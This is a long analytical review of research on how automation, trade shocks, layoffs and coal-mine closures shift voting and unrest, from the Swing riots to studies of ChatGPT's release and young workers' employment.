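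The radical right gained votes from both the mainstream left and the mainstream right. In the 2019 version, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to automation reduced support for pro-trade left parties and liberal right parties by about 1.4 points each, while protectionist left parties made no measurable gain. In the published study, the radical left also gained, by about a third as much as the radical right. Stanig said in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (Dolan, 2022) that the team suspected the decline of labor unions had helped turn the reaction rightward.

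### Whether belief or income moved these votes

Anelli and colleagues also found that exposure worsened both people's economic circumstances and their perceptions of them. More exposed people thought they were more likely to be unemployed within a year, and were more likely to find their household income insufficient. They were also about 13 percentage points less likely to have a permanent contract for each standard deviation of exposure, and having such a contract doesn't depend on what a worker believes about robots. Because the same shock affected both expectations and actual losses, the researchers can't say how much each contributed to the vote, and they did not try to separate them.

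When the researchers scored people by their current occupation, which limited the sample to those in work, exposure to automation still predicted voting for the radical right. They take this as a sign that the threat of automation affects workers it has not displaced. That is plausible, but someone still in work may already have lost hours or a permanent contract, or may have taken a worse job after losing a better one.

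The researchers also replaced the expert scores with scores based on opinion. They averaged, by occupation, the answers to a 1997 survey that asked people in many countries whether new technology would increase or reduce the number of jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure on this measure raised the radical-right vote by 1.3 points, less than half the main estimate. The smaller effect doesn't show that belief matters less than exposure, because the survey asked about jobs in general and the researchers used the answers to rank occupations, not to record what the voters themselves expected.

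Workers who keep their jobs may also become more afraid of machines as robots spread. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* argues that this fear could be stronger among low-skilled workers, whose routine tasks are easier to automate, or among more educated workers, who follow the public debate about robots. If educated workers are more fearful, the exposure measure that Anelli and colleagues used would predict fear of machines poorly, because educated workers usually score lower on it.

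Exposure also lowered people's sense of political efficacy, meaning their confidence that they can understand and influence politics. This could make a radical party more attractive, or it could equally make voting seem pointless. The European vote-choice data cover only people who named the party they voted for, so the radical right's share could rise because other people abstained, even if the party won nobody over. Abstention could not explain the whole effect, though, because for 48 radical-right voters out of 1,000 to become 7.6 percent of the total, 368 of the other 952 would have to stay home.

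### Did robots decide the 2016 US election?

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, asked whether robots had led American voters to choose radical political change. They noted that robots had hurt blue-collar workers without a college degree most, and that this group had moved toward the Republicans. They found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in local labor markets with more exposure to robots, after controlling for trade, offshoring and other explanations.

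They then calculated how the election would have gone if exposure had not risen in the years just before it. In that scenario, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted Democratic, and Hillary Clinton would have won.

The calculation is less dramatic than it sounds, because it reflects how close the election was as much as how important robots were. Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes out of almost 14 million, with a margin of about 0.2 percentage points in Michigan and less than one point in each of the others. Anything that moved one voter in a hundred from one party to the other, whether a campaign visit or a news story, would have changed the result.

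The estimate also depends on turning a difference between places into a change for the whole country. Suppose Trump's vote share is one point higher in an area with many robots than in an otherwise identical area with few. Robots may have raised his share by a point in the first area and not changed it in the second. But robots also make goods cheaper and some firms more profitable everywhere, which could have lowered his share by half a point in both areas. The gap would still be one point, but removing the robots would lower his share by only half a point in the first area and raise it by half a point in the second. A comparison between areas can't distinguish these cases.

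The calculation also holds everything else fixed. Without robots, some manufacturers might have moved production abroad instead, and those layoffs could have changed votes too. The candidates might also have campaigned in different places.

The study also does not measure what voters expected from automation. In its account, the voters who wanted change had already lost out, and the results fit that account about as well as they fit fear of future automation. The Republican share can also rise without anyone changing party. In a county with 480 Republican and 500 Democratic voters, the Republicans win if 30 Democrats stay at home.

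### Robots lowered turnout and Chinese imports did not

Robots seem to have reduced voter turnout in the United States. Chugunova, Juanmarti and colleagues (2021), in *Robots, China and Polls*, compared changes in turnout across US counties between the presidential elections of 2000, 2008 and 2016. One more robot per thousand workers over eight years lowered turnout by 0.64 percentage points. The 2023 version of the paper, which uses somewhat different controls, estimates a fall of about one point. For scale, national turnout in 2000 was about 53 percent of adult citizens.

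The later estimate comes to about 13 fewer voters for each additional robot, or a million fewer voters nationwide in each eight-year period. Acemoglu and Restrepo's results imply that each robot eliminated about six jobs locally, so more people stopped voting than lost work. Some may have been worried workers who still had their jobs, and others relatives of those laid off or people whose wages had fallen.

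The researchers ran the same analysis on Chinese imports, using the same counties and elections. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each shock, as reported in the 2023 version of the paper.

| Outcome | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly household income per adult | $571 lower | $762 lower |
| Growth in manufacturing jobs | About 1 point lower | About 5 points lower |
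| Growth in votes cast for president | 1.0 point lower | No clear change |
| Growth in votes cast for the House of Representatives | 1.3 points lower | 1.8 points higher, of borderline significance |

Robots reduced turnout in presidential elections more than imports did. The difference is statistically significant and remains after the researchers allow for migration, swing states and spending on campaign advertisements. If lost income were what kept people from voting, imports should have reduced turnout at least as much as robots. Robots also reduced employment outside manufacturing, so the losses fell on somewhat different people. But for that to explain the difference, workers outside manufacturing would have to account for nearly all of a large fall in turnout, which the researchers think unlikely.

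Unlike most studies of robots and politics, the one by Chugunova and colleagues also measures expected job loss. They used a national survey from 2000 to 2016 and predicted each person's exposure to robots much as Anelli and colleagues had done in Europe. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 6-percentage-point rise in the share who thought they would probably lose their job within a year, from an average of 9 percent. It was also associated with a 12-point fall in the share who had voted in the last presidential election, from an average of 71 percent. Exposure to Chinese imports was not clearly associated with either.

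The pattern is consistent with expected job loss reducing turnout, but these individual figures are weaker evidence than the county comparison. The researchers predicted each person's exposure from age, sex, education, father's occupation and education, and the region where they lived at 16, then controlled for age, sex, schooling and income. The remaining differences in predicted exposure come largely from family background and childhood region, and the children of manual workers may vote less for reasons unrelated to robots.

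Survey respondents in areas with more robots also had a higher expectation of job loss, by about 2 points, but were not clearly less likely to vote. The margin of error on the voting estimate is nearly 3 points either way, so it is compatible with both the half-point fall per standard deviation in the county data and no fall at all.

### What people think the government can do

To find out why two similar losses had different effects, Chugunova and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 835 Americans in early 2021. Everyone read a newspaper-style article about layoffs at a manufacturing plant, but the stated cause varied at random between labor-saving technology, foreign competition (especially from China), and a management reorganization.

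Readers thought the layoffs were equally damaging whether the cause was automation or trade, but those who read about automation were less likely to think anyone could have prevented them. About half of the automation group called the layoffs inevitable, compared with 30 percent of the trade group. Only 6 percent of the automation group thought the federal government could have prevented the job losses, compared with 21 percent of the trade group. The automation group was also more likely to recommend that the workers retrain for another occupation before looking for a job (28 percent versus 20 percent).

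People who think that no government can help have less reason to choose one. The researchers express this with a standard model of voting:

value of voting = P × B + D − C

People weigh the trouble of voting against the satisfaction it brings and what they would gain if their preferred candidate won, multiplied by the chance that their own vote decides the election. If governments can't prevent automation, that gain is smaller. Chugunova and colleagues include the gain but leave out the chance of deciding the election because it is negligible in a national election. However, the gain should be multiplied by that chance. If the right president were worth $10,000 to a voter with a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, the expected gain from voting would be a tenth of a cent. The belief that government is powerless therefore probably reduces turnout either because people overestimate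 their own influence or because they get little satisfaction from supporting a candidate who can't help.

The experiment did not show that anyone would be less likely to vote. Respondents in all groups agreed strongly that voting is important, and those who read about automation were more likely than those who read about trade to say that politicians paid the problem too little attention. Respondents were young and mostly male, and they answered in 2021, after several years of tariffs and political argument about China. Voters in 2000 or 2008 may have had less faith that a government could do anything about imports.

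Even so, the contrast between robots and imports is among the best evidence that the perceived cause of a loss matters. In the county data, robots and imports led to similar income losses. In the experiment, the layoffs were identical, so only the stated cause could explain the different answers. The experiment adds evidence about what people thought, which the county data lack, though it can't show what they would do. A study of robots alone couldn't rule out that any loss of the same size has the same effect.

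The contrast supports an explanation based on beliefs about government, which are different from expectations about automation. Two workers can be equally sure of losing their jobs, but one may vote because a candidate promises tariffs while the other sees nothing on the ballot that would help.

Parties may have contributed to the fall in turnout. Presidential campaigns ran fewer and cheaper television advertisements in areas with more robots, but not in areas with more Chinese imports. Advertisements in areas with more robots were also more likely to link jobs with trade and less likely to mention social security. The database of advertisements had no category for automation. Campaigns may avoid places where they expect few people to vote, so it's hard to tell whether the reduced advertising or the lower turnout came first.

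Weaker unions are another possible reason turnout fell. Unions register voters and get them to the polls, and *Unions and robots* argues that automation gives workers less incentive to join one. In a thesis on the political effects of automation, Agnolin finds that union membership fell in the European regions more exposed to it. American areas with more automation also had fewer candidates for office from the occupations it affected most, which may have given workers there less reason to vote. Neither explanation depends on what people expect from automation. But Chinese imports hit manufacturing jobs harder than robots did, and many of those jobs were unionized, so if weaker unions lowered turnout, it is unclear why turnout didn't also fall in the areas exposed to imports.

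### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Workers have also attacked the machines. *Political Machinery* mentions riots in Lancashire in 1779 and the Luddite risings of 1811–13 as two of many attempts to stop machines from spreading. The case with the best statistical evidence is the Swing riots, which began in southern England in 1830. Farm laborers had long threshed grain by hand in winter, when there was little other work, and threshing machines took much of that work away. The laborers destroyed machines, burned barns and haystacks, and sent farmers threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing".

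Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. No census of the machines exists, so they used the equipment lists in newspaper advertisements for farm sales and leases. Parishes with more machines had more riots. This correlation alone is weak evidence of causation, because farmers might have bought machines where relations with their laborers were already bad, or avoided them for fear of arson.

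The researchers used the share of heavy soil in a parish as an instrument for threshing machine adoption. Heavy soil suited wheat, and early threshing machines worked better on wheat than on other grains, so farmers on heavy soil had more reason to buy them. The soil long predated any quarrel between farmers and laborers. Using only the differences in adoption that soil predicted, the researchers still found that threshing machines increased unrest.

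Soil may have affected the riots in other ways. A parish that grew mostly wheat had a short, busy harvest and a long slack winter, so its laborers may have been poorer and angrier even without machines. This is hard to rule out, but the pattern of riots fits the researchers' explanation. Machines led to less unrest where laborers could find other work, and to more where enclosure, the conversion of common land to private property, had already made them poorer.

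Both patterns suggest that actual hardship mattered a lot. By 1830 threshing machines had existed for more than forty years, and many laborers had been through winters without threshing work. Their expectations probably came from that experience. But the first attacks were at the end of August, months before most of the winter threshing, so the laborers were also trying to prevent a loss that hadn't yet happened that year. Nobody surveyed them, and the soil instrument can't separate the effects of past losses from the effects of expected ones.

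### When each response appears

Radical-right voting, abstention and machine-breaking appeared under different political conditions. The studies cover different countries and centuries, and none tested which conditions produce which response, so the explanations here are partly conjecture.

Radical-right voting requires a party that offers protection, and most of the European countries in the data had one. Anelli and colleagues describe these parties as promising to take back control from impersonal forces such as trade and technology. Some proposals included taxes on companies that adopt robots. The effect appears quickly, since the researchers measured robots over only the two years before each election.

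People are more likely to abstain when they see a problem but no party that would solve it. For most of the period that Chugunova and colleagues studied, Americans chose between two mainstream parties, neither of which campaigned on automation. Higher support for Trump in 2016 is compatible with lower turnout, because some voters in a county can respond to a new kind of candidate while others give up on politics. The turnout study measures changes over eight years, so it can't show how soon people stopped voting.

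The Swing rioters had neither option, because almost no farm laborers could vote. They also had a target nearby, a machine in a barn in their own parish. They knew the farmer who owned it, and breaking it would bring back some work that same winter. A worker whose employer hires fewer people after installing software has no similar target nearby.

Only the riots clearly count as backlash against a technology. Radical-right parties in Europe were better known for their views on immigration than on robots, and the Americans who stayed home instead of voting took no action against anyone. These nonvoters could easily go unnoticed in a poll or an election result, although the researchers estimate there were about a million of them in each eight-year period.

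These studies also cover a narrow group of workers. According to *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated*, research on the political effects of technology has concentrated on people with low or medium skills, while more educated workers seemed to benefit from technology and tended to support mainstream parties. An accountant who expects to lose work to a machine may vote more regularly than factory workers did, and may be less persuaded by promises to bring back manufacturing.

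## Separating announced losses from realised ones in voting studies

By the time voters in Europe and the United States responded to industrial robots, many had already lost work or pay, so it is hard to separate the effect of fearing losses from the effect of suffering them. Other shocks separate the two better. Chinese imports and factory layoffs show how votes change after jobs have gone. An election held between the announcement of a coal mine's closure and the closure itself can show whether the prospect alone changes votes.

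### Chinese imports and American elections

In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) used a shift-share measure of how much Chinese competition each American local labor market faced. They counted only import growth that came from China's rising export capacity, so that changes in American demand would not distort the results. They then compared congressional districts at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure.

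Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to the House of Representatives rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed district. The estimate only just reached statistical significance, and the Republican share of the vote did not measurably rise. A party can win more seats without winning more votes if its support moves to closer races. For example, if Republicans went from 48, 48 and 70 percent of the vote in three equal-sized districts to 52, 52 and 62 percent, they would go from one seat to three with the same total vote. There are some signs of this pattern in the district results, with Republican gains in competitive districts and losses in safe ones, but those estimates are imprecise.

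By 2016, the more exposed district was also 13.2 points more likely to have switched to a conservative Republican representative, mostly in place of a moderate Democrat. In counties where non-Hispanic white people were a minority, import competition instead raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 points. Only 184 of the 3,108 counties are in that group, and Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way increases the risk of false positives. The effect was smaller in presidential elections, where everyone chooses between the same candidates. The Republican share rose about one point more in more exposed counties, both from 2000 to 2008 and from 2000 to 2016.

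China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but import competition had little effect on which party won House seats in 2004, 2006 or 2008. The Republican gains linked to it began in 2010, after most of the rise in imports. This looks like a response to accumulated losses, but it is weak evidence against an earlier response to the prospect of competition. The comparison starts in 2002, when voters already knew about China's entry, so the baseline would include any early response. The 2010 election also brought in many candidates from the Tea Party, a hard-line conservative movement, and some voters may have been discontented for years before they had someone new to vote for.

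### Imports and the radical right in Western Europe

Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied district results from 76 elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. They used a shift-share measure of the growth in Chinese imports over the two years before each election, with Chinese exports to the United States as the instrument. A region at the 75th percentile had about 50 euros more in new imports per worker than one at the 25th. That difference raised the radical-right vote share by about 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 5 percent. Park's re-analysis of their nationalism results suggests that the true margins of error may be much larger than those reported.

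Data on individual voters provide the most useful evidence for separating fear from loss. People in services and the public sector, whose jobs Chinese factories did not directly threaten, responded about as strongly as others in the same region, so the political response reached well beyond laid-off workers. Colantone and Stanig take this as evidence of sociotropic concern about the region. But the finding doesn't rule out personal losses, since a shopkeeper or teacher in a town that loses its factory may also lose customers, public services or some of their home's value.

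Colantone and Stanig also suggest why these voters moved right rather than toward parties that promised more welfare. After the Second World War, they argue, Western governments won support for free trade by promising to compensate people who lost from it. As capital became more mobile and harder to tax, that promise lost credibility, and voters turned to parties that offered to keep imports out. If this argument is right, compensation should limit a backlash only when voters believe they will receive it.

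### Layoffs and the split between white and Black voters

Baccini and Weymouth (2021), in *Gone for Good*, studied jobs that had actually been lost, whatever the cause. They compared manufacturing layoffs per worker in each American county from 2012 to 2015 with the change in the Democratic vote between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. To exclude local problems that also change votes, they used a shift-share instrument built from layoffs in the rest of the country.

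Layoffs of white workers reduced the Democratic vote share, while layoffs of other workers increased it. Baccini and Weymouth calculate that the Democrats' national vote share would have been 3.6 percent higher if layoffs of white workers everywhere had been as low as in the county at the 25th percentile. This figure has the same weaknesses as the similar calculation for robots.

The researchers used a survey of about 63,600 people to compare voters of different races within the same county. For each additional layoff per hundred workers, the gap between white and non-white support for Hillary Clinton widened by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Most of this widening came from Black voters, whose gap with white voters grew by about two points. Hispanic and Asian voters did not clearly diverge from white voters once the researchers added all their controls. Layoffs also lowered turnout among voters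 of color relative to white voters.

The size of each group's losses can't explain the split. White workers held 81 percent of manufacturing jobs and accounted for 74 percent of the losses, while Black workers held 10 percent and accounted for 13 percent. Black workers lost more relative to their share of the jobs, but they did not move right.

Baccini and Weymouth attribute this to status threat, the fear that one's group is losing its standing. They argue that many white Americans saw factory work as a secure livelihood for people like them, and took its decline as a sign that the country and their group were slipping. Donald Trump's campaign appealed to that feeling and repelled Black voters. In a separate survey from 2016, white respondents in districts with more layoffs were more pessimistic than non-white respondents there about the national economy, the direction of the country and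 the average person's opportunity to get ahead. No such gap appeared in answers about whether their own finances had improved.

That last result is weaker evidence against a financial motive than it seems. The researchers compared white and non-white people within the same district, so they would have found no gap if layoffs had hurt both groups' finances equally. They also used no survey questions about status. Still, the pessimism about opportunity is close to an expectation, and it suggests that seeing layoffs nearby makes people expect less of the future. If so, realised losses may affect votes partly by changing the expectations of people who still have jobs.

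### Swedish layoff notices

Workers receive a layoff notice before they lose their jobs. Dehdari's *Economic Distress and Support for Radical Right Parties* used Swedish notices and election results to estimate that each notice to a low-skilled native-born worker brought the radical-right Sweden Democrats between 0.17 and 0.45 extra votes on average.

Dividing extra votes by threatened jobs gives a rough test of who responded. Every hundred notices produced 17 to 45 extra votes, so the notified workers alone could account for the result if between a sixth and nearly half of them changed their vote. That would be a large response, and relatives or colleagues who kept their jobs may account for some of the votes. A ratio well above one would mean that people other than the notified workers had responded.

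The Swedish estimates don't isolate the effect of prospective job loss, either. Sweden votes every four years, so many people who received notice between elections had lost their jobs by polling day. Researchers could better isolate this effect by comparing workers whose notices were later withdrawn with those who were laid off, or by using only notices from the last weeks before an election.

The effect was stronger in areas with many low-skilled immigrants and in areas with few high-skilled ones. This fits the idea that threatened workers feared competition for the remaining jobs. The notices contained nothing about immigration, so the local setting seems to have influenced how people responded to the same bad news. In *Economic Losers and Political Winners*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues also link the party's rise to job insecurity and stagnating incomes, and suggest that economic anxiety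 worked by weakening trust in institutions and other people. Their evidence is descriptive and can't show which came first.

### American coal counties and the wrong culprit

The ratio of votes to jobs is much higher in American coal counties. Egli, Schmid and Schmidt (2022), in *Backlash to fossil fuel phase-outs*, compared counties that lost mining jobs with matched counties and with neighboring ones. The losses raised the Republican presidential vote share by about 4 percentage points in 2012 and 3.2 points in 2016. The number of extra votes was about three times the number of jobs lost, so the miners who lost their jobs can't account for the whole shift.

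Some of the others will have been husbands, wives and grown children of laid-off miners, who shared the loss of income. Others may have owned homes nearby that lost value, even if they never worked at the mine. *The Capitalization of Coal Phase-Outs into Residential Property Values* (Bruns and Thomsen, 2026) found that residential property near closed coal plants in Germany lost 8.2 percent of its value. People who keep their jobs are therefore an imperfect group for studying the effects of expectation alone.

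Egli, Schmid and Schmidt found the shift in votes only where job losses were large. Miners in the other coal counties heard the same national arguments about the future of coal and had reason to fear for their own jobs, so their counties should have shifted too if fear alone were enough. This suggests that many voters needed to see large losses nearby before the prospect of more changed their votes, though counties with few losses may also have had healthier mines and less to fear.

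Gazmararian (2023) studied the same reversal over a longer period, from 1972 to 2020, and traced it to the shale boom, a change in technology that made gas a cheap substitute for coal. In coal areas, the gas shock increased the Republican share of the presidential vote by 4.9 percentage points, as places that had long voted Democratic changed sides. Yet interviews and an analysis of local media indicate that voters blamed environmental regulation for their community's decline. The backlash was more likely where the shale industry was least visible and residents could see little to suggest that gas was the cause.

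This is one of the closest parallels to automation among these studies. A new technique in one industry undercut another without a vote or announcement, and many of the people it hurt blamed the government.

### German coal regions before and after closure

Germany decided in 2019 to phase out coal and later set closing dates for mines and plants in law, giving people years to respond before the loss. The Local's *Proud of our tradition* (2024) reports that the radical-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 39.3 percent in the June 2024 local elections in Spremberg, a town of 25,000 people in the Lusatian coalfield, while the town's coal plant was still running. Michael Hanko, the party's leading representative there, told reporters that the coming end of the industry was "one of the main reasons" for the party's support, according to TerraDaily. The AfD had been campaigning on the issue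 for years. Around the time of the decision, Clean Energy Wire described its politicians warning at town hall meetings of heavy job losses in a region where more than 16,000 jobs depended on coal.

The timing fits an effect of expectation, but the case lacks a comparison. Lusatia had been losing people since reunification, and ProPublica's *What Germany’s Effort to Leave Coal Behind Can Teach the U.S.* notes that the town of Hoyerswerda had lost more than half of its 70,000 inhabitants. The AfD is also strong in the rest of eastern Saxony, and in September 2024 it won the state election in Thuringia, outside the Lusatian coalfield. A proper test would compare how fast the AfD's vote rose after 2019 in coal towns and in eastern towns with similar histories but no coal.

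The evidence on the closures themselves is better. *Appendix for “Asymmetric Backlash against Structural Economic Change”* (Stutzmann, 2025) describes a comparison of municipalities before and after a coal plant or mine closed, using data on national elections from 1994 to 2021. Closures between 2007 and 2022 reduced the vote for the Social Democrats, the party most closely associated with the issue, and increased abstention, even though the government compensated affected groups and involved unions and employers in the decisions.

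A closure can therefore reduce one party's vote without an equal gain for the radical right. But the data are better suited to finding a loss for the Social Democrats than a gain for the AfD, which was founded in 2013 and had contested only three national elections by 2021. The study also can't show exactly when the response began, because national elections are about four years apart. Some voters may have turned away from the Social Democrats once they heard that a plant would close.

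Car-making regions face a similar wait when a government sets a date for ending sales of new combustion-engine cars, but the evidence is thinner. Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues found that a ban on polluting cars in Milan raised support for Lega, a right-wing populist party. That ban imposed costs on people who owned the cars, so the finding provides little evidence about people who build them. A useful study would compare towns that make engines with towns that make seats or windows, after the announcement and while all the plants are still open. It would have to account for robots, since the car industry has adopted so many that the same workers face both threats.

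### Spain's agreement before the mines closed

Spain's April 2019 election is the clearest case of a vote held after a loss was announced but before it happened. In October 2018, the Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019. At the time of the election, the law on the closures was in force, but the deadline was still eight months away.

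The agreement promised 250 million euros in support and investment for mining areas through 2027. Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger miners would receive 10,000 euros, 35 days' pay for each year of service, and access to retraining. An estimated 1,677 miners and subcontractors were to lose their jobs, so the package came to about 149,000 euros per person. However, much of the money was for local businesses and restoring the land.

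Researchers compared 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces, using five general elections from 2008 to 2019. The Socialist vote share moved in parallel in the two groups until 2016. In 2019, just after the party had arranged to close the mines, its share rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities than in the others. The gain shrank with distance from the nearest mine, and changes in turnout did not explain it.

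This shows that an announced loss wins votes when compensation comes with it only if the miners had not already expected the loss. The industry depended on state aid, and European rules required uncompetitive mines that received it to close by the end of 2018, so many miners probably thought their jobs were lost anyway. For them, the news in October 2018 was mainly that help was coming, and the 1.8 points measure the reward for that help more than the response to the closures. The government also didn't announce uncompensated closures at any comparison group of mines, so nobody can say how many votes the package saved.

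The gains were no larger in municipalities with more miners, so payments to individuals probably don't explain them alone. They were larger in Asturias, where 31 percent of mining workers belonged to a union, than in León and Teruel, where about 20 percent did. Unions had negotiated the deal, held local meetings to explain it and endorsed the Socialists shortly before the vote. Their support may have persuaded people that the promises were real, which would fit Colantone and Stanig's argument. But with only three provinces, anything else that set Asturias apart could also explain the difference.

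The Spanish result concerns the governing party's vote, so it doesn't show that support for the radical right fell. It also covers only one election, held before the deadline. Coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3 percent in 2018 to 2.8 percent in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*. A study of later elections could show whether the gratitude lasted once the industry had gone.

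### Help that arrives after the loss

The United States has mostly compensated workers after layoffs. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition could get retraining and income support if the government certified that trade was the cause. Margalit found that between 2000 and 2004, job losses from foreign competition reduced the president's vote more than other job losses did, but the effect was smaller in places where the government had certified more of the harmed workers.

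Certification was not random. Workers with an active union or a helpful employer may have been more likely to apply, and places with such unions or employers may have differed politically. Still, the result points in the same direction as the Spanish one, and the program reached people who had already lost their jobs, so compensation may reduce a backlash even after the losses have happened.

Money has had a modest effect in Germany. The government pledged about 40 billion euros to its coal regions, 160 times the Spanish package, though for a much larger industry. Social Europe's *Targeted Infrastructure Spending Slows AfD Gains In Germany’s Industrial Heartlands* reports on a wider set of regional programs that began in 2020. A one-standard-deviation increase in infrastructure funding reduced the AfD's vote share by 0.23 percentage points, mostly in regions under the most pressure from economic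 change. General funding for business development had no statistically significant effect overall, and programs to promote democracy had none.

A quarter of a point is small for a party that takes more than a third of the vote in some towns. Timing may be part of the reason, because a new railway takes years to build while the closing date is already public. Baron and Bartl note that in the Ruhr, Germany's old hard-coal region, aid came only after the decline had begun and caused major political conflicts. Lusatia was supposed to avoid this by getting its aid from the start. In a survey covered in Coal Transitions' *German voters would prefer a more ambitious timeline to phase out coal*, new low-carbon jobs could outweigh concern about job losses among voters in coal regions. But the survey described those jobs as part of a policy, while voters in Lusatia have to decide whether they believe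 in jobs that don't yet exist.

### Resource booms move votes too

Economic gains can also change votes. Fedaseyeu, Gilje and Strahan found that Republican candidates gained votes in American areas after shale booms began. Drilling gave residents new jobs and income, and a new reason to support the party friendlier to it. Gazmararian found that the same boom also raised the Republican vote in the coal areas it hurt. Researchers therefore can't tell from the direction of a vote shift whether voters gained or lost. In both cases, people may have supported the party they thought would protect the local industry.

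The pattern extends beyond fossil fuels and the political right. Urpelainen and Zhang found that the jobs and investment from American wind farms increased support for candidates who favored wind power enough to outweigh opposition from people living nearby.

Economic gains also complicate comparisons between places. Suppose the vote share of a party that opposes a technology rises by 2 points in areas the technology harms and falls by 1 point in areas it enriches. The gap is 3 points, so a researcher who treats the enriched areas as unaffected will overstate the backlash by half. Studies of automation face this problem wherever a machine displaces workers in one region and makes firms in another more profitable.

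### What carries over to automation

Voters can punish the government that orders a phase-out, and a rival party can promise to repeal it. Automation usually comes from thousands of separate decisions by employers, and few people in the experiment by Chugunova and colleagues thought the federal government could have prevented the layoffs that automation caused. Voters may therefore respond less strongly to automation at the ballot box, but the coal counties show that people can blame a government for a loss that a technology caused. Incumbents can still be blamed when no one is clearly responsible, though it is harder to predict whom voters will blame.

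A phase-out also has a date and is close to certain, while most workers see automation as a risk. Suppose an announced closure raises a miner's expected risk of job loss from 10 to 100 percent, and news about AI raises an office worker's from 16 to 20 percent. If votes respond in proportion to expected risk, the news has less than a twentieth of the closure's effect. People may respond more than proportionally to certainty, which would widen the difference. Estimates from coal towns therefore need scaling down before they are applied to a general fear of automation.

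For the same reasons, compensating workers before they lose their jobs is harder to arrange for automation. The Spanish government knew which mines would close and could negotiate with a union that represented the miners. Nobody has a list of the translators or clerks who will lose work to software over the next five years, and many of them have no union. At the Spanish rate of 149,000 euros a worker, compensating a million displaced workers would cost 149 billion euros. Help after the loss, along the lines of Trade Adjustment Assistance, doesn't require predicting who will need it, but someone would have to decide whether each applicant had lost their job to automation.

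## Using ChatGPT's release to study political attitudes

Office workers have no set date for automation, unlike coal miners, who can look up the year their mine will close. The closest equivalent so far is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and anyone with an internet connection could watch a machine write a letter or a piece of code. Three groups of researchers have used the release to study politics. *Distributive conflict in the age of AI* (Balcázar, Becher and Stegmuller, 2024) compares Americans interviewed just before and just after the release. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) follows British students in fields more and less exposed to AI. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compares how American counties voted in 2020 and 2024.

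If many people had already lost their jobs to AI by the time they answered a survey or voted, these studies would mix the effects of expecting to lose a job with the effects of losing one, as the robot studies do.

### How much work AI had taken

Humlum and Vestergaard found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to official records through December 2024. They then compared changes in pay and hours between chatbot users and similar people who did not use chatbots. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent, and the researchers found no effect even among daily users. The work itself changed more, with about 17 percent of users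 in workplaces that promoted chatbots taking on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced.

This comparison would miss any harm that affected users and non-users equally. If chatbots lowered every journalist's pay by the same amount, the gap between journalists who used them and those who did not would stay at zero.

American payroll records show that young workers' employment has fallen well behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month through June 2026. From November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers in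 exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

Employment of young people fell because employers hired fewer of them, not because they laid more of them off. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly hand whole tasks to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap as an early indicator rather than an estimate of what AI caused. When they control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 to 9 percent. The gap was also much smaller in a national census survey for 2024, at about 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

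The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the Danish data end eighteen months before the American data, and Humlum and Vestergaard also found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations. But employment fell no faster at the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Firms may also have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work later, in which case it was employers who acted on an expectation.

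### Who still has only expectations

It is useful to study expectations in a period when people talk a lot about automation but few have lost work or pay to it. Anyone whose pay, hours and job are all unchanged has lost almost nothing so far, so if their vote changes after ChatGPT's release, lost income is not the reason.

For most experienced workers, this period had lasted at least until June 2026. A 45-year-old accountant who has heard for years that AI will replace accountants, and still has the same job, is a good subject for such a study. (The accountant may have a 23-year-old child who can't find work, so it helps to ask about the household as well.)

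The period when fear could be studied separately from real difficulty in finding work is over for young people in exposed occupations. The American shortfall had already reached 15 percent by July 2025, so a survey of people in their early twenties after that date would capture both. Researchers could easily overlook this, because a study that checks only for layoffs would count a graduate who never gets a first job as unaffected.

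### Exposed jobs were weakening before the release

Some of this difficulty began before ChatGPT was released. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate unemployment risk in 22 broad groups of American occupations. In the AI-exposed groups, risk began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after the release. University graduates from 2021 onward also entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, a gap that opened before the release.

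The changes followed interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. Exposed occupations seemed to do much worse after ChatGPT's release when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, but the release explained almost nothing more once they let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate. They call the release "a faulty natural experiment" for studying AI's effect on jobs.

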